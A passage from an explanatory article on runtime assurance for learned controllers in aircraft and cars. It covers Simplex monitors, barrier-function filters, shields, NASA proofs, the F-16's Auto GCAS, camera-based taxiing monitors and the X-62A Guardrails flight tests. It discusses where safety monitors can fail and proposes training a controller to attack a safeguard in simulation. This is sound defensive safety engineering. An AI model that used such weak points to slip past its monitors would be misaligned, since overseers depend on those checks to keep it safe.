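Braking strength matters much more. If a wet road halves it to 2.5 m/s², the monitor must act at about 83.6 metres. A monitor that still used the dry-road figure would brake at 42.8 metres, and the car could hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Engineers can have the monitor estimate how slippery the road is, but then safety depends on that estimate. They can instead have it always assume a wet road, but then on a dry road it would often intervene when there is no danger, braking about 40 metres too early.

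### How aviation guidance describes the same parts

The main industry standard for this design is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), from the international standards body ASTM. NASA's guidance is *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023). Both add a component, left implicit in the basic Simplex description, that checks sensor data before the monitor and the backup use them.

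| Part | Name in F3269-21 | Name in NASA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted or learned controller | Complex Function | Complex function |
| Check on sensor data | Input Manager | Input assurance |
| Monitor | Safety Monitor | Monitoring function |
| Switch | RTA Switch | Switching decision logic |
| Backup controller | Recovery Function | Alternative or backup function |

The standard also defines "Predefined Bounds", the limits that the system must never cross, such as the position of the obstacle. The "Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold" is the point at which the monitor switches to the backup, such as 42.8 metres before the obstacle. Designers derive the threshold from the bounds. The 2017 edition listed the delays that the gap between them must allow for: the time to process sensor data, the time to decide, the time for the backup to start acting, and the time the aircraft takes to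 respond.

ASTM counts any violation of the bounds as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. If a car with this kind of safeguard hit the obstacle, its designers could not blame the learned controller, because the safeguard was there to handle that controller's mistakes.

The bounds are of little use where the backup can't work. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, describe how designers find such gaps. Designers list the conditions in which the learned function should operate, and for each one they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they have to build it or forbid operation in those conditions. For example, a drone whose only backup is a parachute that needs 40 metres to open has no protection below 40 metres. Its designers could add a second backup that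 lands the drone immediately when it is flying low.

The standard lets the learned function fall short of the assurance level its task would normally require, but the monitor, switch and backup must meet that level. Because these parts are simple, engineers can assure them with conventional methods such as DO-178C, even at level A. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, one goal of the standard is to let the learned function improve after certification without engineers having to repeat all the work.

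There is disagreement about how much evidence the learned function itself still needs. Brat and Pai say that adding a safeguard doesn't reduce developers' duty to show that the function works. They see the standard as more lenient, because it promotes runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the usual development process. But under the standard, designers also should not use a safeguard to make up for a poorly designed function.

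A simple calculation supports NASA's caution. Suppose the safeguard fails once in every million times it is needed. If the learned controller needs it once every thousand hours, an accident happens about once in a billion hours, which meets the usual target for airliners. If the controller needs it every hour, an accident happens about once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows. This calculation assumes that the controller and the safeguard fail independently. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that conditions that disable the learned function should not also disable the monitor or the backup.

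### Filters that adjust a command

A safety filter changes a learned controller's command as little as it can while keeping the machine safe. If the controller commands a descent that is slightly too fast, the filter can slow the descent, whereas switching to a backup would replace the whole command, for example with an emergency climb.

A common kind of filter uses a control barrier function, written *h*, which measures how much margin is left. It is positive inside the limit and zero at it. For an altitude floor, *h* can be the aircraft's height above the floor. The filter requires that

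*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*αh*

The left side is how fast the margin is changing, so it is negative when the aircraft descends. The number *α* limits how quickly the aircraft may use up its remaining margin. With *α* = 0.1 per second, it may lose at most a tenth of that margin per second, so it may descend at up to 20 m/s at 200 metres above the floor, at up to 5 m/s at 50 metres, and not at all at the floor.

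If the learned controller commands a descent at 12 m/s, the filter allows this at 200 metres but reduces the speed to 5 m/s at 50 metres. With several controls, such as pitch and roll, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the controller's.

The condition keeps the aircraft above the floor because the permitted rate of descent falls as the margin shrinks. If the aircraft starts 200 metres above the floor and always descends as fast as the filter allows, its height above the floor after *t* seconds is 200e^(−0.1*t*) metres. This is about 74 metres after 10 seconds and 27 metres after 20. The height approaches zero but never reaches it.

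A larger *α* gives the learned controller more freedom, but the aircraft must then be able to slow its descent more quickly. When descending at the fastest permitted rate, it needs an upward acceleration of *α*²*h*. With *α* = 0.1 and a height of 200 metres, this is 2 m/s². With *α* = 1, the aircraft could descend at 200 m/s from the same height but would need an upward acceleration of 200 m/s², about 20 times gravity, which would kill the pilot or break the aircraft. The condition would still guarantee safety if it were met, but no real command could meet it. A proof that uses a barrier function therefore has to show that the controls are strong enough to meet the condition everywhere inside the limit.

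### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

Finding a suitable barrier function is hard for a machine with many variables and limited controls. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by repeatedly simulating a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state during flight. Their method, Guardrails, can supervise a learned controller or a human pilot, and they have flown it on a modified F-16 fighter with a pilot at the controls.

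The simulation covers a fixed number of seconds. The software records the smallest margin during the manoeuvre, such as the lowest height above the floor. It also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as steady level flight, because the simulation stops there. The safety margin is the smaller of the two results, and if it is zero or more, the current state is recoverable. The states that pass this test form an implicit safe set. Nobody has to define its boundary in advance, because the software can test each state when the aircraft reaches it.

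Suppose an aircraft is descending at 20 m/s and its backup takes one second to respond, then pulls up at 5 m/s². It loses 20 metres before the pull-up begins and 40 metres during it, for a total of 60. If it starts 200 metres above the floor, the margin is 140 metres. If it starts at 50 metres, the margin is −10 metres, so the aircraft is outside the safe set even though it is still above the floor. At 200 metres, this backup could recover from a descent of up to 40 m/s, while the barrier condition with *α* = 0.1 allows only 20 m/s. Simulating the actual manoeuvre can therefore leave the learned controller more freedom than the barrier condition does.

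The choice of backup manoeuvre determines how much freedom the learned system has. Guardrails used a 180-degree turn away from the boundary at constant height. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary at 150 m/s needs about 4 kilometres to turn away if it banks at 30 degrees, but only 1.3 kilometres at 60 degrees, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. At 60 degrees, everyone aboard feels twice the normal force of gravity. A gentler turn is more comfortable, but the safeguard has to intervene much earlier.

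Guardrails then blends the two commands:

(1 − *λ*) × requested command + *λ* × backup command

The blending factor *λ* is the weight given to the backup, and it rises from 0 towards 1 as the margin shrinks. Singletary and colleagues calculate it as e^(−*βh*), where *h* is the simulated margin and *β* sets how close to the boundary the backup begins to matter. With *β* = 0.02 per metre, the backup has a weight of 6% at a margin of 140 metres, about 50% at 35 metres and 100% at zero. If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² downwards and the backup commands 5 m/s² upwards, an equal blend gives 2 m/s² upwards.

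A blend of a safe command and an unsafe one can be unsafe. If a learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an even blend heads straight for it. The proof relies on the backup having full control by the time the margin reaches zero, when its manoeuvre can still succeed, and doesn't require every blend to be safe. In this case the aircraft would avoid the obstacle, but the blend might spoil a good route to the left.

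Blending also needs less computing than the usual filters. With a simulated margin, those filters have to calculate how the margin would change with every small change in the aircraft's state, which takes a lot of computing as the number of variables grows. However, blending doesn't search for the smallest correction, and its calculations still depend on a model of the aircraft. The model Singletary and colleagues used treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind, so the proof strictly applies only to an aircraft that behaves like that.

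### Shields for discrete actions

Some learned models choose from a short list of actions that can't be blended, such as opening or closing a valve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a safeguard for these models called a shield. Engineers write down a safety rule and a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. An algorithm then works out in advance which actions are safe in each state.

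For example, a tank might overflow at 100 litres and have a valve that adds up to 2 litres a second when open. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. If it opens when the tank holds 95 litres, the tank could hold 101 by the time the valve can close. This danger is easy to miss because the tank holds at most 97 litres after one second.

The algorithm finds this by working backwards. It starts with every state that obeys the rule and removes those in which no action is certain to avoid a violation. One such state is 99 litres with one second left before the valve can close. It then removes 97 litres with two seconds left, because that can lead to the state just removed. It repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. The remaining states are the recoverable set, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system inside it. In this example,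 it blocks opening the valve when the level is above 94 litres.

Engineers can place the shield before or after the learned model. A shield placed before the model gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after it lets the model choose any action and replaces only unsafe ones. Both can also work during training, so that a model can learn by trial and error without taking unsafe actions, such as flooding a tank. But if the shield corrects unsafe choices and training doesn't penalise them, the model may go on making them, in which case engineers must keep the shield in place after training.

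The difficulty is that the algorithm has to account for every possible state, and ten quantities with ten possible levels each give 10 billion of them. Engineers can simplify the model by grouping similar states, but if it leaves out something that can happen in the real surroundings, the shield may allow an unsafe action.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex design with shielding or switching for machines that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. These models would help interpret scenes and plan, but would not control the machine directly. The proposal is a research agenda rather than a tested system, but it suggests that these safeguards remain relevant as models become more capable, because a shield or monitor depends on what the machine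 can physically do and not on how the model works.

### What NASA proved

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, used a computer program that checks mathematical proofs to verify the Simplex design itself. The NASA team described the machine and its software together, including the machine's continuous motion and the separate moments at which the monitor checks it. They first applied the method to an automatic braking system.

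Their proof treats the learned controller as a black box. To apply it to a particular machine, engineers have to show three things:

- The machine starts in a safe state.
- Between checks, nothing the learned controller can do makes the machine unsafe, and if the monitor then takes control away, the machine is in a state the backup can handle.
- From any such state, the backup keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

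If all three hold, the machine never breaks the safety rule, whatever the learned controller computes. The proof is therefore the same for a neural network with 600,000 weights as for one with a trillion. But engineers need to know the physical limits on what the controller can do. If the learned controller in the braking example could accelerate at 8 m/s² instead of 2, the figure of 42.8 metres would be wrong.

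*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a second paper by the same team, applies the proof to three drone tasks. In one, a drone follows another and must not get too close. If the follower flies at up to 20 m/s and can slow by 5 m/s², and the leader never drops below 10 m/s, the gap can shrink by 1 metre during a 0.1-second check interval and by another 10 metres while the follower slows down. The monitor must therefore act while the gap is still 11 metres above the minimum. The proof also showed that the method needs a maximum time between checks, which would be 2 seconds with these figures. Engineers relying on simulation could easily have overlooked this requirement.

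A backup can avoid a collision without stopping the machine. In another task, two drones approach head-on in a narrow space between buildings, and the backup moves one sideways while it keeps flying forwards. Suppose that each drone flies at up to 10 m/s, they must stay 20 metres apart, and the one that moves aside can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². It needs 2.8 seconds to move 20 metres sideways, and the monitor may detect the danger 0.1 seconds late. In those 2.9 seconds the drones can close the distance by about 59 metres, so the backup has to start when they are about 79 metres apart. Once the other drone is far enough behind, the learned controller can take over again. Slagel and colleagues proved that the manoeuvre is safe and that the drone can reach a state where the learned controller may resume.

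The remaining task is to keep a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular area. The aircraft can't stop in the air, so the backup turns it around and flies it back towards the centre. The outer zone, where the backup takes over, has to be as wide as the distance the aircraft can fly between checks plus the full width of its turning circle. At 30 m/s, with a turning radius of 100 metres and a check every 0.1 seconds, that comes to 203 metres, 200 of them for the turn.

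### What the guarantee depends on

If the machine starts in the recoverable set and all the assumptions hold, it is guaranteed to stay within the stated limits whatever the learned controller does. The table shows what each assumption means in the braking example and how the monitor can allow for a weaker assumption.

| Assumption | In the example | If it is only partly true |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s² | At 2.5 m/s², the monitor must act at 83.6 metres |
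| Sensors | Distance and speed are exact | If the obstacle could be 1 metre closer and the car 0.5 m/s faster than measured, it must act at 45.9 metres |
| Timing | A check every 0.1 seconds, and brakes that work at once | If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, it must act at 46.9 metres |
| Backup | The brakes work, and stopping is safe | If the brakes can fail or a truck is close behind, no distance is enough |

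Designers can protect against an error by switching to the backup earlier if they know how large the error can get, but not if it has no known limit, as when a sensor doesn't detect the obstacle at all. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that mechanical damage can also change how a machine responds to its controls, so a backup designed for the intact machine may no longer work.

The software also needs protection, and Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, the simple software always runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the design is meant to tolerate. If a learned model shares a computer with its monitor and uses all the processing time, even a flawless monitor may act too late. One solution is to run the simple software on its own chip.

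The guarantee also covers only the limits that engineers wrote down. For example, a car that brakes for every obstacle obeys its distance limit but may never reach its destination.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Designers usually don't let the monitor use anything a learned model produces, because an error in the model could then disable the safeguard against that error. This makes the monitor reliable but often crude. For example, a simple obstacle detector can detect that something is near the road but not which lane it is in, so the car may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

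*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when a monitor can safely use learned outputs. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which guards against a learned model that fails to see an obstacle. The monitor in Perception Simplex uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm with a known detection limit. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

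This formula sets a maximum speed. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* 0.2 metres, the monitor would be certain to detect a box 0.6 metres high from 40 metres away. A car with the brakes and timing of the earlier example could then travel at no more than about 19.3 m/s. Above that speed, the monitor might detect the box too late for the car to stop.

Synergistic Simplex adds information from the learned model about where the lanes are. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles further away. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the borrowed output relates to the function that the monitor guards, which here is obstacle detection:

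- Independent outputs are allowed. Lane detection is independent if it doesn't use the results of obstacle detection and obstacle detection doesn't use its results.
- Upstream outputs, which feed into obstacle detection, are not allowed. If a learned step that cleans up sensor data deleted a pedestrian, both the obstacle detector and the monitor would miss the pedestrian.
- Downstream outputs, which depend on obstacle detection, are excluded because they would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

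Bansal and colleagues proved that with an independent output, the car keeps its original protection when obstacle detection fails, as long as lane detection works. They argue that assuming lane detection is correct is no worse than assuming the brakes work, because a car with faulty lane detection is in danger with or without the new link.

This argument is reasonable, but the car has less protection with Synergistic Simplex than with Perception Simplex when both functions fail. Suppose that a lane error causes an accident 20% of the time, an unguarded obstacle error causes one 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the monitor 40% of the time. If both errors occur, the formulas give a 60% chance of an accident with no monitor, 20% with Perception Simplex and 36% with Synergistic Simplex.

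It therefore matters how often lane detection and the learned function fail together, which the proof doesn't address. Even if neither uses the other's results, low sun or heavy rain may make both fail at once. In the simulated car, both came from a single driving model using the same camera and LiDAR data. This goes against the spirit of Brat and Pai's recommendation that the monitor should withstand whatever makes the learned function fail. A lane detector with its own camera and separately trained software would be safer.

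Bansal and colleagues used simulations to test what the monitor gains from the extra information. They made the learned model miss a stationary obstacle, and ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
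| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

None of the designs hit the obstacle in the next lane, so Perception Simplex's stops for it were unnecessary, and the lane information prevented most of them. But the tests took place in clear daylight with no other traffic. They also assumed that lane detection was correct, so they did not test the failures that incorrect lane information could cause.

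Synergistic Simplex can also pass information the other way. When the learned planner proposes an unsafe action, the monitor sends back the limit that the action would break, and the planner makes a new plan. The monitor checks the new plan too, and brakes if that is also unsafe. This carries less risk than using learned outputs in the monitor, because every plan must pass the same check before the car follows it. In a separate simulation with a different planner, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs even though it failed to detect an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car was so close to the obstacle that the monitor had to brake.

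## What happened when automatic safeguards were tried on aircraft?

Proofs about runtime assurance depend on assumptions about controls, sensors and timing, and flight is a good way to check those assumptions. F-16 fighters have used an automatic safeguard in routine service since 2014. Researchers have also added monitors to neural networks that steer aircraft on the ground, and in 2024 test pilots tried to push a modified F-16 past software-enforced limits.

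### Why warnings were not enough for F-16 pilots

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. DefenceTalk reports 34 such F-16 accidents and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004. Some pilots lose consciousness in hard turns, when acceleration drains blood from the brain. Others lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long.

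The F-16 had visual and audible warnings long before it had an automatic system. Such warnings have saved many lives, but they don't work when the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unable to fly, as the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains. They also have to come early enough for the pilot to react, and in a jet that often dives on purpose, that can be before the pilot has done anything wrong. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, note that operators often ignore or disable systems that give too many needless alerts.

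Another remedy was a button that makes the computer recover the aircraft. This helps pilots who know they are disoriented, but many don't know.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a case in which a warning could not help because the pilot was unconscious. A student fainted in a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity), and the F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, saw it happen from another jet and repeatedly radioed the student to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft automatically rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

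### How the system chooses its moment

The software that saved the student was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed. It follows explicit rules and contains no learned model. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also override it.

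A fixed trigger altitude would not work, because the height an aircraft needs to recover depends on its speed *v* and the angle *θ* of its dive. In a 5 g recovery, roughly 1 g goes into holding the aircraft up and 4 g into bending its path upwards. The height lost is then about

*v*²(1 − cos *θ*) / (4*g*)

At 250 m/s, a jet loses about 210 metres of altitude recovering from a 30-degree dive and about 800 metres recovering from a 60-degree one. If the system always took over at 500 metres above the ground, it would act too late to prevent a crash in the steep dive and more than two seconds earlier than necessary in the shallow one.

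Auto GCAS therefore acts based on how much time is left to react. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, test pilots dived at the ground at many angles and did not want to have less than about 1.5 seconds left. The designers set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. By then a pilot in control would normally have pulled up, but the aircraft can still recover.

Given these figures, no warning could do the same job. If a pilot needs two seconds to hear a warning, understand it and pull up, the warning has to sound with at least two seconds left, so it would sound during dives that pilots consider normal. An automatic system doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait until hardly any pilot would still be diving on purpose.

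### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked their requirements in this order:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without interruption.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Because of this order, the system switches itself off if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is. A recovery based on the wrong orientation could pull the aircraft into the ground.

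Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise rank avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This ranking can save more lives because pilots may switch off a system that interrupts them too often. Suppose one version prevents 99% of collisions when it is on, but pilots switch it off on a fifth of flights. It prevents about 79% of collisions overall. A version that acts later and prevents only 95% does better if pilots leave it on.

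The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force was slow to adopt it, and the programme stopped after an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. With the hours included, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

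Further development and testing, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, with no failures. If those tests were typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 0.2% per recovery, with 95% confidence. A safeguard that acts only in emergencies is much easier to test than a controller that must work correctly all the time, because testers can create the emergency repeatedly.

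### How many pilots it has saved

In December 2026, Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. His statement appeared in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), which reported that Israel's F-16s would soon get the system.

The reported number of aircraft saved has not changed for years. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) already gave a total of 12 F-16s, plus three F-22s, after a disclosure by the Air Force Safety Center. The system may have saved no F-16 since April 2022, but perhaps more likely the company is repeating an old figure. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved.

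The total also depends on what counts as a save. Lockheed Martin counts only one of the three F-22 cases, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. In that 2020 case, the system recovered the aircraft after a disoriented pilot in Alaska had rolled it past vertical and was diving at about 600 mph. In a 2016 case that Lockheed Martin leaves out, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot pulled up. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot had not realised the aircraft was descending and, without the warning, would probably have gone below the minimum altitude or hit the water.

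People also helped in some of the other recoveries, which makes the system's contribution less clear. Popular Science describes two pilots who fainted over the Nevada test range, regained consciousness while the system was pulling the aircraft up, and helped with the recovery. The system probably saved both pilots, because they might not have woken in time without it.

Accident rates can be compared without judging individual saves. According to the VAIL Project, no F-16 has flown into the ground since the Air Force installed the system more than eight years ago. Before that, there were about 2.6 such accidents a year. Even if better training and a smaller fleet had cut the rate to one every two years, the chance of eight years with none would be only about 2%. The project's claim doesn't come with a list of the aircraft or dates it covers, but if it is right, it is stronger evidence than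 the count of saves.

### The argument from lack of time

Advice, however accurate, can prevent an accident only if someone can notice it, decide what to do and act before recovery becomes impossible. O'Sullivan's radio calls were completely accurate and came from an expert who could see the danger.

The time available to respond varies widely in aviation. Planners may have hours to consider a reroute from SMART. TCAS gives crews about 35 seconds, enough to obey an instruction but not to debate it. Auto GCAS acts with less than a second left, too late for a pilot to obey an instruction. In the 2016 F-22 case, the warning worked with almost ten seconds left. The aircraft was 1,540 feet above the sea and falling at 9,400 feet a minute, and the pilot was disoriented but conscious.

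Warnings are therefore still useful. A well-designed system can warn the pilot first and take over only if the pilot doesn't respond in time. Warning earlier is a poor substitute for the takeover, because it produces more false alarms and an unconscious pilot still can't respond.

A machine can't necessarily make a decision well just because a person has too little time to make it. The Space Shuttle's engine controller also had to act within seconds, and in 1985 it shut down an engine because of faulty sensors. Auto GCAS has an easier task because hitting the ground is always wrong, the terrain is already mapped, and one manoeuvre works in almost every case.

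### Fitting it to other aircraft

An automatic safeguard needs controls that software can operate. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight-control computers, which engineers must replace before installing Auto GCAS. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that this has delayed the programme by two years, to the end of 2028. After one of these aircraft crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's air force asked the US Air Force to speed up the work, though it is unclear whether the system would have prevented the crash.

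Light aircraft present a different problem because they climb slowly. Suppose a small aeroplane is flying at 60 m/s towards a ridge 300 metres above it. If it climbs at 5 m/s, it needs a minute and 3.6 kilometres to clear the ridge, so a system that could only climb would have to act very early. The aeroplane could turn away within about 400 metres by banking at 45 degrees. The VAIL Project therefore recommends at least three escape manoeuvres for slower aircraft: straight up, up and left, and up and right. The software picks whichever avoids the terrain.

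LeClair and colleagues tested such a system with a commercially available autopilot on 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. It avoided the terrain when pilots recreated real fatal accidents, and rarely interfered with normal flying. The flights also revealed critical deficiencies in the system's NASA software, so the F-16's record can't serve as evidence for a light aircraft with different software and a different recovery manoeuvre.

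### Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera

Auto GCAS constrains a human pilot. Collins Aerospace, working on a problem set by Boeing, instead put monitors around a neural network used to steer an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. Cofer (2020) describes the design in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. The network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images, and a conventional controller could then steer the aircraft towards the centreline.

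The monitors had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily. Three of them estimated its distance from the centreline by other means:

- A GPS monitor added up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. This was usually the preferred estimate.
- A conventional vision program looked for the painted line in the camera image. It took over if GPS failed or became less accurate than the camera, and it could also correct the GPS position.
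- An inertial monitor worked from measured acceleration, starting from the last good estimate, when neither of the others was available.

The inertial monitor came last because its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration shifts the estimated position by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. A separate confidence monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the network's training data, and the system used the result to help determine when it could return to normal operation after an intervention.

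Software selected the most reliable position estimate and issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Collins generated this software from a formal specification, with a proof that it was correct. Slowing down makes a later stop much shorter. An aircraft moving at 10 m/s, pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline and braking at 2 m/s², drifts about 4.3 metres sideways before stopping. At 5 m/s it drifts only 1.1 metres. Slowing also gives the network time to correct itself, so the aircraft may not have to stop on the runway.

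To test the monitors, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how many runs there were or whether any used a real aircraft, so the tests demonstrate the design but do not give a failure rate.

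The network is still useful when GPS can locate the aircraft, because smooth steering needs a more precise and continuous position estimate than a monitor does. A monitor only has to know roughly how close the aircraft is to the edge. The monitors are also not fully independent of the network or of each other. The conventional vision program uses the camera too, so glare could mislead both it and the network. The vision program can also correct the GPS position, so its mistake could spread to the GPS monitor.

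He and Schumann (2024) extended the idea at NASA in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. They tested two separately trained networks in the X-Plane flight simulator, with a camera on the aircraft's right wing. One network was good overall but slightly biased when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline. The other did better on that side but made large errors far out on the opposite side. Both steered the simulated aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors.

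Each simulated run took about three minutes, limiting one computer to about 480 a day, so He and Schumann used a statistical model to choose the next test, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Their runtime monitor used the results to select a network for each situation. If the active network no longer met its requirements, the monitor could switch to the other one, or to a conventional fallback if neither was good enough.

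Using a second network could avoid many unneeded stops, but it makes the monitor more dependent on the simulations. Unlike a proved backup, a second network is only known to work in conditions like those of the tests. A dirty lens could also affect both networks at once.

Boeing is still working on the problem. In August 2025, it presented its investigation of an AI-based auto-taxi system as part of a partnership with EASA, but the agency's announcement did not include any results (EASA, 2025).

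### Trying to break the limits on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and fly under AI control. In September 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School used it to test Guardrails, the safeguard that simulates a backup turn and blends it with the pilot's commands. Singletary and colleagues report 14 test scenarios over five flights and describe them as the first use of a barrier-function method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

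Guardrails had to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, the altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the aircraft inside a virtual boundary, or geofence. The pilots tried to break these limits. In one test, the pilot flew straight at the geofence, and Guardrails turned the aircraft until it was flying alongside the boundary. For about 25 seconds, the pilot kept trying to roll towards the boundary while the software cancelled nearly all of the command.

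The hardest tests combined all the limits. In one, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it out of the forbidden area. A level turn at that angle needs about 3.9 g, so the aircraft could barely have turned tighter without exceeding the 4 g limit. The pilot flew away, then flew at the boundary again while descending. When the aircraft reached the altitude floor, the pilot pulled up hard, and Guardrails allowed the climb but held the commanded load to 4 g. Another test lasted ten minutes, with repeated attempts to break the limits.

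The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the geofence throughout. The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because Guardrails restricted only the command and the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model predicted. Under ASTM's strict definition, even this would count as a failure of the safeguard. A small overshoot at 4 g is harmless in an F-16, and Singletary and colleagues say a margin on the command or a better model could remove it.

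The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing it down toward the floor. As it neared the floor, the software took more control and pushed it up, then handed control back, and the pilot pushed down again. Giving the backup more control near the floor would reduce the bobbing, but the designers wanted the pilot to keep some control there. Guardrails also began to intervene rather far above the floor, which was safe but left the pilot less room than necessary.

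A human pilot gave the commands in every flight, so these flights tested the safeguard but not a learned controller. In theory this makes no difference, because the proof holds for any command. But a neural network could change its commands faster than a person can move a stick, which might cause motions in the real aircraft that the simplified model leaves out. The floor was also imaginary and more than three miles above the ground, so the tests did not need the accurate terrain map that Auto GCAS depends on.

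In other tests, in September 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The controllers had to obey the training rules that keep human pilots away from the ground and each other, and safety pilots aboard could switch them off. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, said the safety pilots did not need to do so during the dogfights. A high minimum altitude gives a safety pilot time to take over, but relying on one would offer little protection close to the ground. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that test pilots have since used AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile.

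### How the evidence compares

| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Neural-network taxiing | Guardrails on the X-62A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what gave the commands | Human pilots | Neural networks | Human test pilots |
| Tests | 1,670 automatic recoveries | NASA: simulation only; Collins: number and setting not reported | 14 scenarios in flight |
| Highest failure rate consistent with no failures, at 95% confidence | About 0.2% per recovery | Cannot be calculated | About 19% per scenario |
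| Everyday use | Since 2014 | None | None |

The 19% figure for Guardrails excludes the small overshoots in g. It also makes the system look somewhat worse than it was, because one scenario could include several attempts to break a limit. But 14 successes, however impressive, are too few to show that a safeguard is reliable.

The evidence for Auto GCAS is by far the strongest because it includes real emergencies. It supports the idea that simple software can wait until the last moment and then take control safely. It is weaker evidence about learned controllers, which may need the safeguard far more often than pilots do.

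The taxiing experiments did put safeguards around neural networks, but they provide the weakest evidence. A better test would be to train a controller to break the limits and then let it fly the X-62A under Guardrails. It could try millions of attacks in simulation and use the most successful ones on the aircraft, whereas the test pilots had only five flights to find a weakness.

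## What can a rule-based safeguard miss or make worse?

Auto GCAS has an accurate map of the ground and an escape manoeuvre that almost always works. Other automatic protections have injured or killed people because they acted on false data or used a fallback that was wrong for the situation. The software on the Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas flight 72 contained no learned model and followed its written rules exactly.

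### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

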